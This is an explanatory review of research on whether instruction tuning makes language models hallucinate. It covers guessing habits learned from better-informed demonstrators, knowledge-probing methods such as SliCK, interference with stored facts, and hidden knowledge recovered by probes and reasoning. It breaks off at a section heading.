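# Does instruction tuning teach language models to hallucinate?

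## What instruction tuning does, and what counts as a hallucination

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to carry out requests instead of only continuing text. Developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on example requests paired with good answers. Tuning makes the model much easier to use. However, tuned models also produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Some researchers suspect that the tuning examples partly cause these errors, even when every example answer is true.

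In a 2023 talk summarised by the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman used a film to illustrate the suspicion that instruction tuning teaches models to hallucinate. Suppose a model's original training text covers *Star Wars* well enough for the model to give its genre, but contains nothing about the spin-off film on Han Solo. The tuning examples include a question asking for that film's name, with the correct answer, "Solo". Training on this example pushes the model to give an answer it had no basis for. Later, a user asks the tuned model about something unrelated, such as the birthplace of a little-known sculptor. The dispute is over whether the film example has made a false answer to the user's question more likely.

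### From base model to instruction-following model

In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To do this well over a large body of text, the model has to learn many facts, which it stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The result is a base model. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, writes that such a model is awkward to talk to. It may answer a question, but it may also respond with more questions or a remark on the question's importance, since ordinary writing contains all of these continuations.

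Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective and changes the text. Developers collect prompts together with the answers they want and train the base model to reproduce those answers. When the prompts are instructions and the aim is a model that follows requests, SFT goes by the name of instruction tuning. For a prompt q and an answer a, made up of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

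L(θ) = −log p_θ(a | q) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model assigns. The loss is the negative log-probability of the given answer, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain to produce that answer word for word. If a base model already gives "Sci-Fi" a probability of 0.9 as the genre of *Star Wars*, its loss on that example is about 0.1. If it gives "Solo" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9.

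The formula has no term for whether the model already knew the fact. It depends only on how probable the model found the target answer, and it doesn't reward "I don't know" even when that would be the honest reply. It also doesn't specify how the weights should change to lower the loss. Training might store this one question-answer pair. It might also make the model more likely to name a film whenever a question asks for one, which lowers the loss too, but by less. Goldberg considers storing single pairs harmless and the broader change dangerous, and much of the later research tests which of them happens.

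Developers get their example answers from human writers or from other, usually stronger, language models. Volunteers wrote the conversations in OASST1, a widely used collection. For Alpaca, another well-known set, an OpenAI model wrote the answers, which were then used to train a smaller model. Neither kind of source has information about what the base model has learned. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) pointed out early on that a model will act with more confidence than its own knowledge warrants if it imitates someone better informed, and with too little if it imitates someone less informed. As an example of too little confidence, Goldberg notes that a small model trained on the output of a larger one may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

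In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an ordinary instruction dataset was unfamiliar to a base model. They split the answers in the English part of OASST1 into single claims and checked each claim that the model would have to supply from its own knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, could recall 79.4% of these claims with reasonable consistency. It did not reliably know the remaining fifth, although the figure depends on how strictly one tests for recall.

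### Two errors under one name

Writers on language models use "hallucination" loosely, and some apply it to a summary that contradicts its source. This report is about factual errors, which the experiments mostly study with closed-book questions, where the model must answer from its weights without documents or search. Even in this narrower sense, the word covers two different failures.

A lost answer is a tuned model's wrong answer to a question that the base model answered correctly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination similarly, as a failure on facts that the model knew after pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and explicitly distinguishes these failures from errors caused by gaps in what the model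 learned in pretraining.

An invented answer is a specific answer, given as fact, to a question whose answer the model never learned. Schulman warns of such answers in his example. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also study them in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using questions that need concepts beyond the base model's knowledge, such as a request for the biography of an obscure person.

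Losing knowledge and inventing answers can occur separately, as a hypothetical example shows. A base model can answer 60 of 100 questions. After one kind of tuning, it still answers those 60 correctly but makes up answers to the other 40. After another kind, it answers 50 of the 60 correctly and ten wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Those ten errors count as lost knowledge rather than invention, because the base model could answer those questions. An accuracy test would rank the first tuned model higher, 60 to 50, even though it invented 40 answers and the second invented none.

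Gekhman and colleagues measure accuracy, which suits their purpose. Their test questions share no facts with their training questions, so a tuned model still can't answer questions the base model couldn't, and any difference in accuracy between two tuned models must come mostly from facts the base model had. But accuracy can't be used to count made-up answers, because a made-up answer and an honest refusal both score zero.

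Invented and lost answers also have different explanations. A habit of answering without knowledge directly explains invented answers, but it explains lost answers only if it also interferes with recall that used to succeed. Damage to stored facts explains lost answers, but it cannot explain inventions where the model had no stored fact to damage. An experiment can therefore give good evidence that tuning on unfamiliar facts causes lost answers and still leave open whether it causes inventions.

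When a tuned model wrongly answers a question it could answer before tuning, the fact may be gone from its weights, or the weights may still hold it while the model gives a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination and do not try to tell them apart. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses they observe may be failures of recall.

### How researchers estimate what a model knows

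Both definitions depend on what the base model knew before tuning. Researchers test this by asking the model questions, because nobody can extract a list of facts from its weights. Gekhman and colleagues devised a procedure for this called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) and applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. Their questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short, single-answer questions made from entries in the Wikidata database.

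A base model may not answer a bare question, so they place each one at the end of a 4-shot prompt, after four solved questions of the same kind. For example, the question about Ron Konopka's occupation (he was a geneticist) follows solved questions about the occupations of a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician. Because the choice of examples affects the reply, they ask every question in ten such prompts with randomly chosen examples.

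For each prompt, they record one greedy answer, formed by taking the most probable token at every step. They then sample 16 more answers at temperature 0.5, which makes the choice of tokens random but still favours the likelier ones. With ten prompts per question, this gives ten greedy and 160 sampled answers. A program compares each answer with the reference answer and accepts only an exact match. They compute the fraction correct, P_Correct, separately for greedy and sampled answers, and use these two values to determine the category.

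| Category | Correct greedy answers, of 10 | Correct sampled answers, of 160 | Example question and right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | at least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
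| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Known categories are HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown. For the capital of Toledo District, a part of Belize, some prompts led to Punta Gorda and others to Belmopan, the national capital. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the samples. Asked about Benedict, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. So it gave false answers to an Unknown question before any tuning, though the four confidently answered examples in the prompt encouraged it to. Showing that tuning causes invention requires a comparison with this starting point.

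SliCK rests on the assumption that a model knows whatever it can be prompted to say. A fact counts as Known if the model answers correctly even once in 170 attempts, on the reasoning that it must then have some association with the fact. But a correct answer can also be a lucky guess. If each sample independently had a one per cent chance of being guessed correctly, 160 samples would contain at least one correct answer about 80% of the time. Some questions are also much easier to guess than others. SliCK classified under 5% of the training questions about which country a place is in as Unknown, compared with more than half of those about where a person was born. PaLM 2-S may have stored more about countries, but there are also few countries to choose from, and a place name often hints at the right one.

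The opposite error is also possible, because a model may hold a fact that none of the prompts brings out. Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies in which models encoded more than they expressed. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently or given at a different level of detail. If the model had always placed Benedict in Minnesota, the state that contains Hubbard County, the question would still have counted as Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that the program had marked wrong and found that 90 were in fact wrong.

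The available check nevertheless supports the Unknown category. No model in the comparison of tuning sets scored above 3.2% on Unknown test questions, whose answers the training questions could not have supplied. The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which shows the model the right answer and asks whether it is true. When that method labelled a similar share of questions Unknown, the tuned model answered many more of them correctly than it did SliCK's Unknown questions, so the label was less accurate. SliCK was also less accurate when it used fewer than ten prompts per question.

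Other groups test their models' knowledge differently, so "known" means something different in each paper. Kaplan and colleagues use 20 prompts with three examples each, and in their main experiments keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Kang and colleagues score unfamiliarity on a graded scale. For trivia questions, they sample 12 answers from the base model and count the wrong ones, and for multiple-choice questions, they use the negative log-probability of the right option. Becker and colleagues, who study long answers, write five questions about each claim and sample two replies to each question. They call the claim known if at least two of the questions get a reply that supports it and no more than two get a reply that contradicts it.

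The differences matter most for lost answers. Kaplan and colleagues mainly report losses of facts that the base model gave correctly under every prompt. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a WeaklyKnown fact can also count as lost, even though the base model's preferred answer was wrong from the start. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Four views of what tuning changes

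More than one of the following views could be true of the same model. Schulman, Goldberg and Gao hold that training a model on answers it could not have known teaches it a guessing habit, a tendency to give a specific answer whether or not it has the knowledge. On the fixed-store view, which Gekhman and colleagues trace to a 2023 hypothesis by Zhou and colleagues, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and tuning changes only its access to that knowledge and the style of its replies. Kaplan and colleagues argue that tuning changes the knowledge itself through interference, in which the weight changes that store a new fact damage facts already stored nearby. A fourth view is that tuning on unfamiliar facts changes little that matters, because invention begins in pretraining and survives wherever scoring penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Vempala presents a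 theoretical argument for both causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

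## The view that tuning teaches a habit of guessing

### Imitating someone who knows more

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Leo Gao made the earliest of the arguments that tuning teaches a habit of guessing. His argument is about behaviour cloning, which trains a model to make recorded human demonstrations as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with written answers as the demonstrations. In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao argues that the model learns to guess because the demonstrators act on information that the recording leaves out. A person who already knows a fact has no reason to ask about it or look it up. A model trained on that person's behaviour learns to ask and check no more often than the person did, even though it has less information.

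Gao describes how the model copes with the missing information by means of an identity from probability theory:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the demonstrator writes, h is the information the demonstrator has and the model lacks, and the sum runs over every value h might take. P(h) is the probability the model gives to each value, and P(x | h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knew that value would write x. One way to sample from P(x) is to draw h at random from P(h) and then write what a demonstrator who knew that value would write. A perfect imitator's output therefore looks just like that of someone who guesses and then writes as though they had looked up the answer.

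Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a little-known sculptor, and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to Lyon, 0.3 to Turin and 0.2 to Ghent. The demonstrators all know the answer and simply state it. A demonstrator who knew it was Lyon would always write "Lyon", and one who knew it was Turin or Ghent never would, so

P("Lyon") = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5

The same sum gives 0.3 for "Turin" and 0.2 for "Ghent". Nobody who knows the birthplace writes "I don't know", so that reply gets a probability of zero. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a sampled answer is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. The other 62% of answers are wrong but worded just as confidently. If one demonstrator in ten doesn't know the birthplace and says so, the model will output "I don't know" a tenth of the time, regardless of how often it lacks the answer itself.

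The model's probabilities in this example are fine as predictions of what a demonstrator would write. The overconfidence appears when someone treats a sample from them as an answer. Gao adds that developers could in principle put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but the model would silently guess at any item they forgot. Weaker reasoning has the same effect as missing information. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will still use a calculator as rarely as they did.

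The same argument applies to pretraining. People writing ordinary text usually know what they are writing about too, and Gao counts even prompting OpenAI's GPT-3 as behaviour cloning, of whatever demonstrations its pretraining text contained. So a base model should already guess. Instruction tuning adds examples in which a well-informed person nearly always answers, where someone writing ordinary text would sometimes have changed the subject.

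Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) treat the same problem formally in *Shaking the foundations* and show that a guess can also mislead the model afterwards. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. When the model has to choose without knowing the arrangement, it gives each box a probability of one half, which is reasonable. But because the opened box always held the prize in the records, the model then treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is. It predicts a prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is still one half.

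Their remedy is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, an action that carries no information about where the prize was. A language model might make the same mistake in a biography by guessing in the first sentence that the person was born in Lyon, then describing a childhood there.

### Schulman's knowledge graph

John Schulman applied the idea to instruction tuning in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he said a language model holds something like a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. A "genre" link, for example, might join *Star Wars* to science fiction. In his account, during fine-tuning the model learns a function that operates on the graph and outputs token predictions.

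In his *Star Wars* illustration, the graph contains the film's genre, so that example adds no fact and teaches the function to give correct answers. "Solo" is missing from the graph, so a function that only looks things up can't produce it. Training on that example therefore pushes the function towards producing answers that it did not find in the graph.

The model might learn either of two rules. Under both, it gives the stored fact if there is one. If there isn't, a model following the cautious rule says "I don't know", while one following the guessing rule names something plausible. The genre example fits both rules equally well, but the "Solo" example fits only the guessing rule.

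Neither human annotators nor other language models have access to the graph, so they cannot avoid such examples. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because its graph is smaller than ChatGPT's.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested a version of this prediction on two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. Before tuning, they asked each model trivia questions. If the model answered correctly, they kept its answer as the training target; otherwise, they used "I don't know". They then tuned the 7B model on either its own targets or the 13B model's, and tested it on 17,524 questions held back from training. After five passes through the training data, the results were as follows.

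| Model that supplied the targets | Wrong answers | Correct answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (the tuned model itself) | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| 13B | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

Tuning on the larger model's targets raised the number of wrong answers by an average of 125% across the five training lengths Wee and Baghdadi tried, and they conclude that the hypothesis is correct. But the number of correct answers also rose, by an average of 11%. The model tuned on these targets had become more willing to answer, often correctly. In the table, it attempted 1,569 more questions, for a net gain of 861 correct answers and 708 wrong ones.

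The experiment also changed the number of refusals along with the familiarity of the answers. The 13B model failed fewer questions, so its targets contained fewer refusals, and Wee and Baghdadi think this is why the tuned model declined less often. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar answers would require keeping the number of refusals equal and changing only which questions have refusals as targets.

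Schulman's prediction was about models that copy ChatGPT's ordinary replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several such models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by tuning LLaMA models on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7B model and from 20% to 15% for the 13B model. Meanwhile, the share of outputs that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to about 98%.

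More confidence with less accuracy fits Schulman's argument. However, an accuracy score does not separate invented answers from refusals, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the models were trained on conversations and then given a different kind of test. When they tuned the same models on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Those answers came from the same better-informed model, so learning from such a model does not in itself lower accuracy.

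### Memorising or generalising

Goldberg restates Schulman's argument and limits it to what he calls knowledge-seeking requests, where the user expects a true answer from the model's own knowledge. This excludes requests for a story or for a summary of a supplied text. When a training answer states a fact the model does not know, the model may memorise the question and answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but of little use, or it may generalise from them and learn to make things up. Goldberg says the argument provably holds, but it shows only what a model would learn if it generalised from unknown facts, not how much this happens.

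The loss from the "Solo" example shows why both outcomes are possible. The probability of "Solo" is the probability that the model names any film, multiplied by the probability that it chooses "Solo" if it does. If these are 0.01 and 0.1, the result is the earlier figure of 0.001, which gives a loss of 6.9. Learning to always name a film when a question asks for one would reduce the loss by 4.6, and would also change how the model answers questions about other films. The remaining 2.3 disappears only if the model learns this particular title, which doesn't help with other questions.

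A model could well learn to guess first and memorise the unfamiliar facts later. Readiness to answer lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, whereas the model has to learn each unfamiliar fact separately. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar examples much more slowly than familiar ones. Once the model has memorised an example, the loss on it is close to zero, so training on it hardly changes the weights. Memorising therefore removes the pressure to guess, but perhaps only after the habit has formed.

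Examples with known answers also encourage a model to answer readily, which is not a fault in itself. Generalising from the examples counts as learning to make things up only if the model has an internal signal that differs between facts it has and facts it lacks. Without that signal, it could not treat the "Solo" question differently from the genre question, so the known examples alone would teach it to answer everything and the unknown ones would add nothing.

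The signal also has to be general. If the model registered unfamiliar films and unfamiliar sculptors separately, it could learn to ignore the signal for films and stay cautious about sculptors. The signal must also affect the model's answers, either before tuning or during tuning on known facts, because a model that answers every question regardless of the signal has no caution to unlearn.

There is good evidence that the signal exists. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions. In Wee and Baghdadi's experiment, the 7B model tuned on its own targets attempted 7,040 of the test questions, got 94% of those right, and declined 10,484. It must have had some cue to which questions it could answer, perhaps one as crude as the obscurity of the subject, and the training had taught it to act on that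 cue. The studies of unexpressed knowledge that Kaplan and colleagues cite are less helpful here, because they do not show that a model can detect a gap in its knowledge.

It is less clear that base models act on the signal before tuning. The base model in the SliCK tests gave only false answers when asked about Benedict, though the prompt called for an answer. If base models mostly guess already, tuning on unknown facts may preserve the habit more than create it.

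### A guessing habit is not a change in knowledge

Schulman assumes that tuning changes only the function that reads a model's stored facts, not the facts themselves. A model could therefore acquire a habit of guessing without gaining or losing any facts. Whether tuning also alters the stored facts is a separate question, because it could damage them with or without making the model more likely to guess.

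Researchers often conflate these claims. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives over-fitting on new facts as a reason tuned models fabricate answers, but over-fitting usually means memorising particular examples, which Goldberg considers harmless. Gekhman and colleagues start from the conjecture that unfamiliar answers teach a model to hallucinate, but then study how well the model uses knowledge it already had. Kaplan and colleagues treat the guessing habit as a possible explanation for lost answers, although Schulman's warning was about answers the model never had.

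Gudibande and colleagues stay closer to the original argument. They hold that a modest amount of tuning leaves a model's knowledge largely unchanged and mainly trains the model to extract what it knows. They infer that developers may want to avoid introducing new knowledge during tuning, because the model would otherwise learn to guess.

### The objection that tuning changes every weight

Readers of Goldberg's post questioned the assumption that tuning leaves a model's stored facts unchanged. One reader, KastanDay, took Schulman to mean light tuning that changes only the last few layers of the network. Developers more often train all the weights, or use LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of additional weights. KastanDay argued that if training reaches the stored facts, it updates the knowledge graph along with the answers, so it is essentially more pretraining,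 and that pretraining does not teach a model to lie. Another reader, rama100, agreed that tuning would make "Solo" more probable the next time someone asked, which is the desired result. This reader also asked why training only the last layers would leave the graph untouched.

One answer is that storing "Solo" helps only with questions about that film. A later reply on the same page gives the example of a model tuned on the populations of some countries. Even if tuning can change every weight, the model still has no figures for the other countries, and it may have learned to give figures for them anyway.

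The claim about pretraining is also doubtful. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that learned attributes of a set of individuals during pretraining. For individuals the models had never seen, the best prediction was the overall frequency of each attribute value, but the models became overconfident in wrong values as soon as they began to acquire knowledge. Pretraining can therefore produce confident guesses, as Gao's argument implies. This answers the objection, but it also weakens the case for blaming tuning in particular.

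Changes to a model's stored knowledge can also be slow. In the same experiments, tuning on new individuals quickly lowered performance on the old ones, while the models took longer to learn the new ones. Until a model has learned about the new individuals, the training answers about them remain unfamiliar and can still encourage guessing.

Kaplan and colleagues tested which weights have to change for a model's stored facts to change. They tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on 8,000 Known and 8,000 Unknown facts, and checked it on other facts that it had known before tuning. When they trained all the weights, the model learned 94.6% of the Unknown facts and answered 78.0% of the check questions correctly. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave almost the same result. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between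 tokens, the model learned 1% of the Unknown facts and answered 93.1% of the check questions correctly. LoRA gave little protection against forgetting, with final accuracy on the check questions no higher than 84%.

The readers were therefore right that ordinary tuning changes what a model has stored. However, attention-only training comes close to the situation Schulman described, since the model trained on 8,000 answers it did not store. If this taught it to guess, guessing did little harm to its recall of known facts. The experiment does not show whether the model also invented more answers to questions beyond its knowledge, because Kaplan and colleagues scored it only on facts it had known or that appeared in training.

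The objection refutes a strict reading of Schulman's picture, in which tuning never changes the model's stored knowledge. It weakens Gao's argument less, since that argument requires only that the people writing the demonstrations know more than the model. A different reply to Goldberg cited OpenAI's InstructGPT study, in which a tuned model hallucinated less than its base model.

### What the view predicts

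If tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model a habit of guessing, the model should also guess more on unrelated questions. A model tuned on unfamiliar film titles should invent birthplaces for sculptors more often than a model tuned on the same number of familiar titles. The comparison model needs tuning too, because any question-and-answer tuning encourages a model to answer. The most direct evidence would be fewer "I don't know" replies and a matching rise in invented answers. Lower accuracy on facts the model knew before tuning would be weaker evidence, since damage to its stored knowledge could also cause it.

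Kaplan and colleagues reason that if tuning teaches a habit of guessing, the subject and form of the new facts should make little difference. They test this with fictional places, some with lifelike names such as Bergadena and others with random codes for names. A code should be at least as unfamiliar to the model as a lifelike name, so learning which country a coded place is in should encourage guessing at least as much. In their tests, training on the codes caused almost no lost answers, while training on the lifelike names caused many. They attribute those losses to interference. This is evidence against a guessing habit as the main cause of lost answers, but much weaker evidence about invented answers, which they did not count. A model might also learn to guess about codes without extending the habit to ordinary names.

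Removing the unfamiliar items from the training set should reduce the harm, because the remaining items don't favour the guessing rule over the cautious one, though they don't teach the model to abstain either. Relabelling the unfamiliar items as "I don't know" should reduce the harm further, because the relabelled items fit only the cautious rule. In Gao's terms, relabelling replaces a demonstrator who knows more than the model with one who knows exactly as much. The Decoder reports that Schulman thought examples could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it would need reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, to learn when to express it. Results from the 7B model that learned from its own targets suggest that matched examples can teach some of the timing too.

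The labels have to match the particular model, however. Labels from a better-informed model should leave some of the guessing in place.

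## The view that knowledge is fixed before tuning and only its use changes

The main claim of the fixed-store view is that tuning changes how a model uses its stored facts but does not change the facts themselves. Schulman's account of guessing only assumes this. If a base model answers a question correctly and the tuned model gets it wrong, then on this view the fact is still in the weights and the tuned model fails to retrieve it.

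One argument for this view is that tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The same fact may appear many times in the pretraining data, in many wordings, while a tuning set can be as small as a thousand examples, almost none of which mention that fact. Training on so few examples could easily change whether the model answers a question or follows it with another one, and how long and confident its answer is. It seems less likely to erase thousands of facts that the examples never mention.

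### From knowledge bases to superficial alignment

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues tested how much factual knowledge language models hold after pretraining, with no further training. They compared the models with knowledge bases, which are databases of entries such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Their test, LAMA, turns such entries into sentences with a missing word for the model to fill in. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, did about as well as a knowledge base that standard extraction software had built from a text collection known to contain the facts.

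Some of that apparent knowledge was easy guessing. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that removing the easy items from LAMA lowered the accuracy of a smaller version of BERT from 32.5% to 23.3% on one group of facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on another.

Geva and colleagues (2021) then proposed a place for the store. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they interpreted each feed-forward layer as a large lookup table. In simplified form, the layer computes

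FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the vector that represents the text so far, the kᵢ are keys and the vᵢ are values. The function f turns the match between x and each key into a weight, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, describe the keys as corresponding to representations of the input and the values as producing distributions over outputs. For a question about a sculptor's birthplace, the name and the attribute "birthplace" would form the key, and the value would favour the right city.

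In this picture, tuning could cause a wrong answer by changing the value, so that the right key leads to the wrong city. It could also change the vector x that reaches the layer, so that the question no longer matches its key even though the key and value are intact. If the fixed-store view is right, tuning should disrupt the matching but leave the stored values intact.

The best-known statement of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023). "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that, if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They collected 1,000 prompts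 and answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand, with varied prompts and a uniform style of answer.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) groups the support for the hypothesis into three lines: developers can adapt a base model with few examples, by updating few of its weights, or with a well-designed prompt alone. It also notes that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities", so critics have been able to attack readings that its supporters may not hold. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that these successes show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. The hypothesis implies that a small set of examples is enough, but finding that one is enough does not prove the hypothesis, because larger sets or longer training could still alter stored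 facts.

### Instruction following from responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that models need even less teaching than LIMA suggests. They trained two 7-billion-weight models, OLMo and Llama 2, on only the responses from a tuning set. This training cannot teach a model which response belongs to which instruction. When a language model picked the better of two replies to general instructions, the response-tuned models beat ordinarily instruction-tuned versions more than 40% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models won less than 10% of the time.

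Hewitt and colleagues explain that a base model already gives a good response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction, but gives still higher probabilities to text that isn't a response at all. Training on narrow tasks, such as writing poems from titles or solving school mathematics problems, also produced models that followed general instructions, though training on chess games did not. A model tuned on the mathematics problems gave a largely normal recipe when asked for tiramisu.

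They also managed without training. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a probability from a short hand-written program:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a candidate token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. The program's three rules gradually make the response more likely to end, lower the probability of a few formatting and hedging words, and penalise words already used. Llama 2 with these rules beat the version tuned on the LIMA examples about 24% of the time. The rules did not change the model's weights, so it contained exactly the same facts as the base model.

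These results strongly support the claim that base models can already follow instructions and that tuning brings out this ability. They provide little evidence about factual knowledge, because the judge compared whole responses and nobody checked which facts the models retained after training. Response-only training can also teach facts, since the responses contain them. Hewitt and colleagues included the rule against certain words partly because base models tend to produce likely strings such as "I don't know". Suppressing those strings could make a model invent more answers even if its stored facts did not change.

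### Facts that models hold but do not state

Unlike the view that tuning overwrites knowledge, the fixed-store view predicts that when a tuned model fails on a fact the base model knew, some method that does not supply the answer can recover the fact. The prediction does not apply to facts the base model never knew.

For the prediction to be true, models must at least be able to hold facts that they don't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. They collect many possible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and give every answer a score S. The degree of knowledge is then

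K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One of Gekhman and colleagues' questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave five different answers. "Volvo" was right, and the other four were wrong, including "BMW", which makes an engine with the same code. The model never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it by hand. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. If S is the probability that the model would generate the answer, "BMW" scores highest, at 0.76, and K is 3/8. If S is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, K is 5/8. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations for the question and answer. With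 the probe's score as S, all eight pairs were ranked correctly, so K was 1.

They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each of three tuned models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not memorise the answers. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% higher for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

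A probe may succeed partly by detecting which answers look plausible in general. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by having the probe compare answers to the same question, including many wrong ones to which the model itself assigned high probability. But recognising an answer is still easier than recalling it, and a high rank does not show that any ordinary use of the model would produce the answer.

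More recent work reaches hidden facts by letting models reason before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Most of the questions were simple and didn't require multiple steps. The study sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and dataset, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

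Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-answer accuracy on a set of hard questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The filler contained no information about the questions, so the additional correct answers must have come from the weights. Recalling related facts also helped. When the researchers switched reasoning off and supplied the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, minus any statements that gave away the answer, the model recovered most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong final answers more often.

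In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such unreachable facts are. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the text that preceded it there. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

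GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In models built for reasoning, using it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This is good evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves answers instead of working them out. The size of the gap between encoding and knowledge is less informative, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one task, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. A passage of about a hundred words can also make an answer easier to guess.

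A general cue to reason has a much smaller effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already reasons by default, raised its recall on two question sets by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

All these experiments support the premise that models store more facts than their answers contain. None of them compares a tuned model with its own base model, so the missing facts may have been just as hard to retrieve before tuning. Calderon and colleagues found the largest recall failures on rare facts and reversed questions, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the model first learned the facts.

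### Bringing back facts that training seemed to erase

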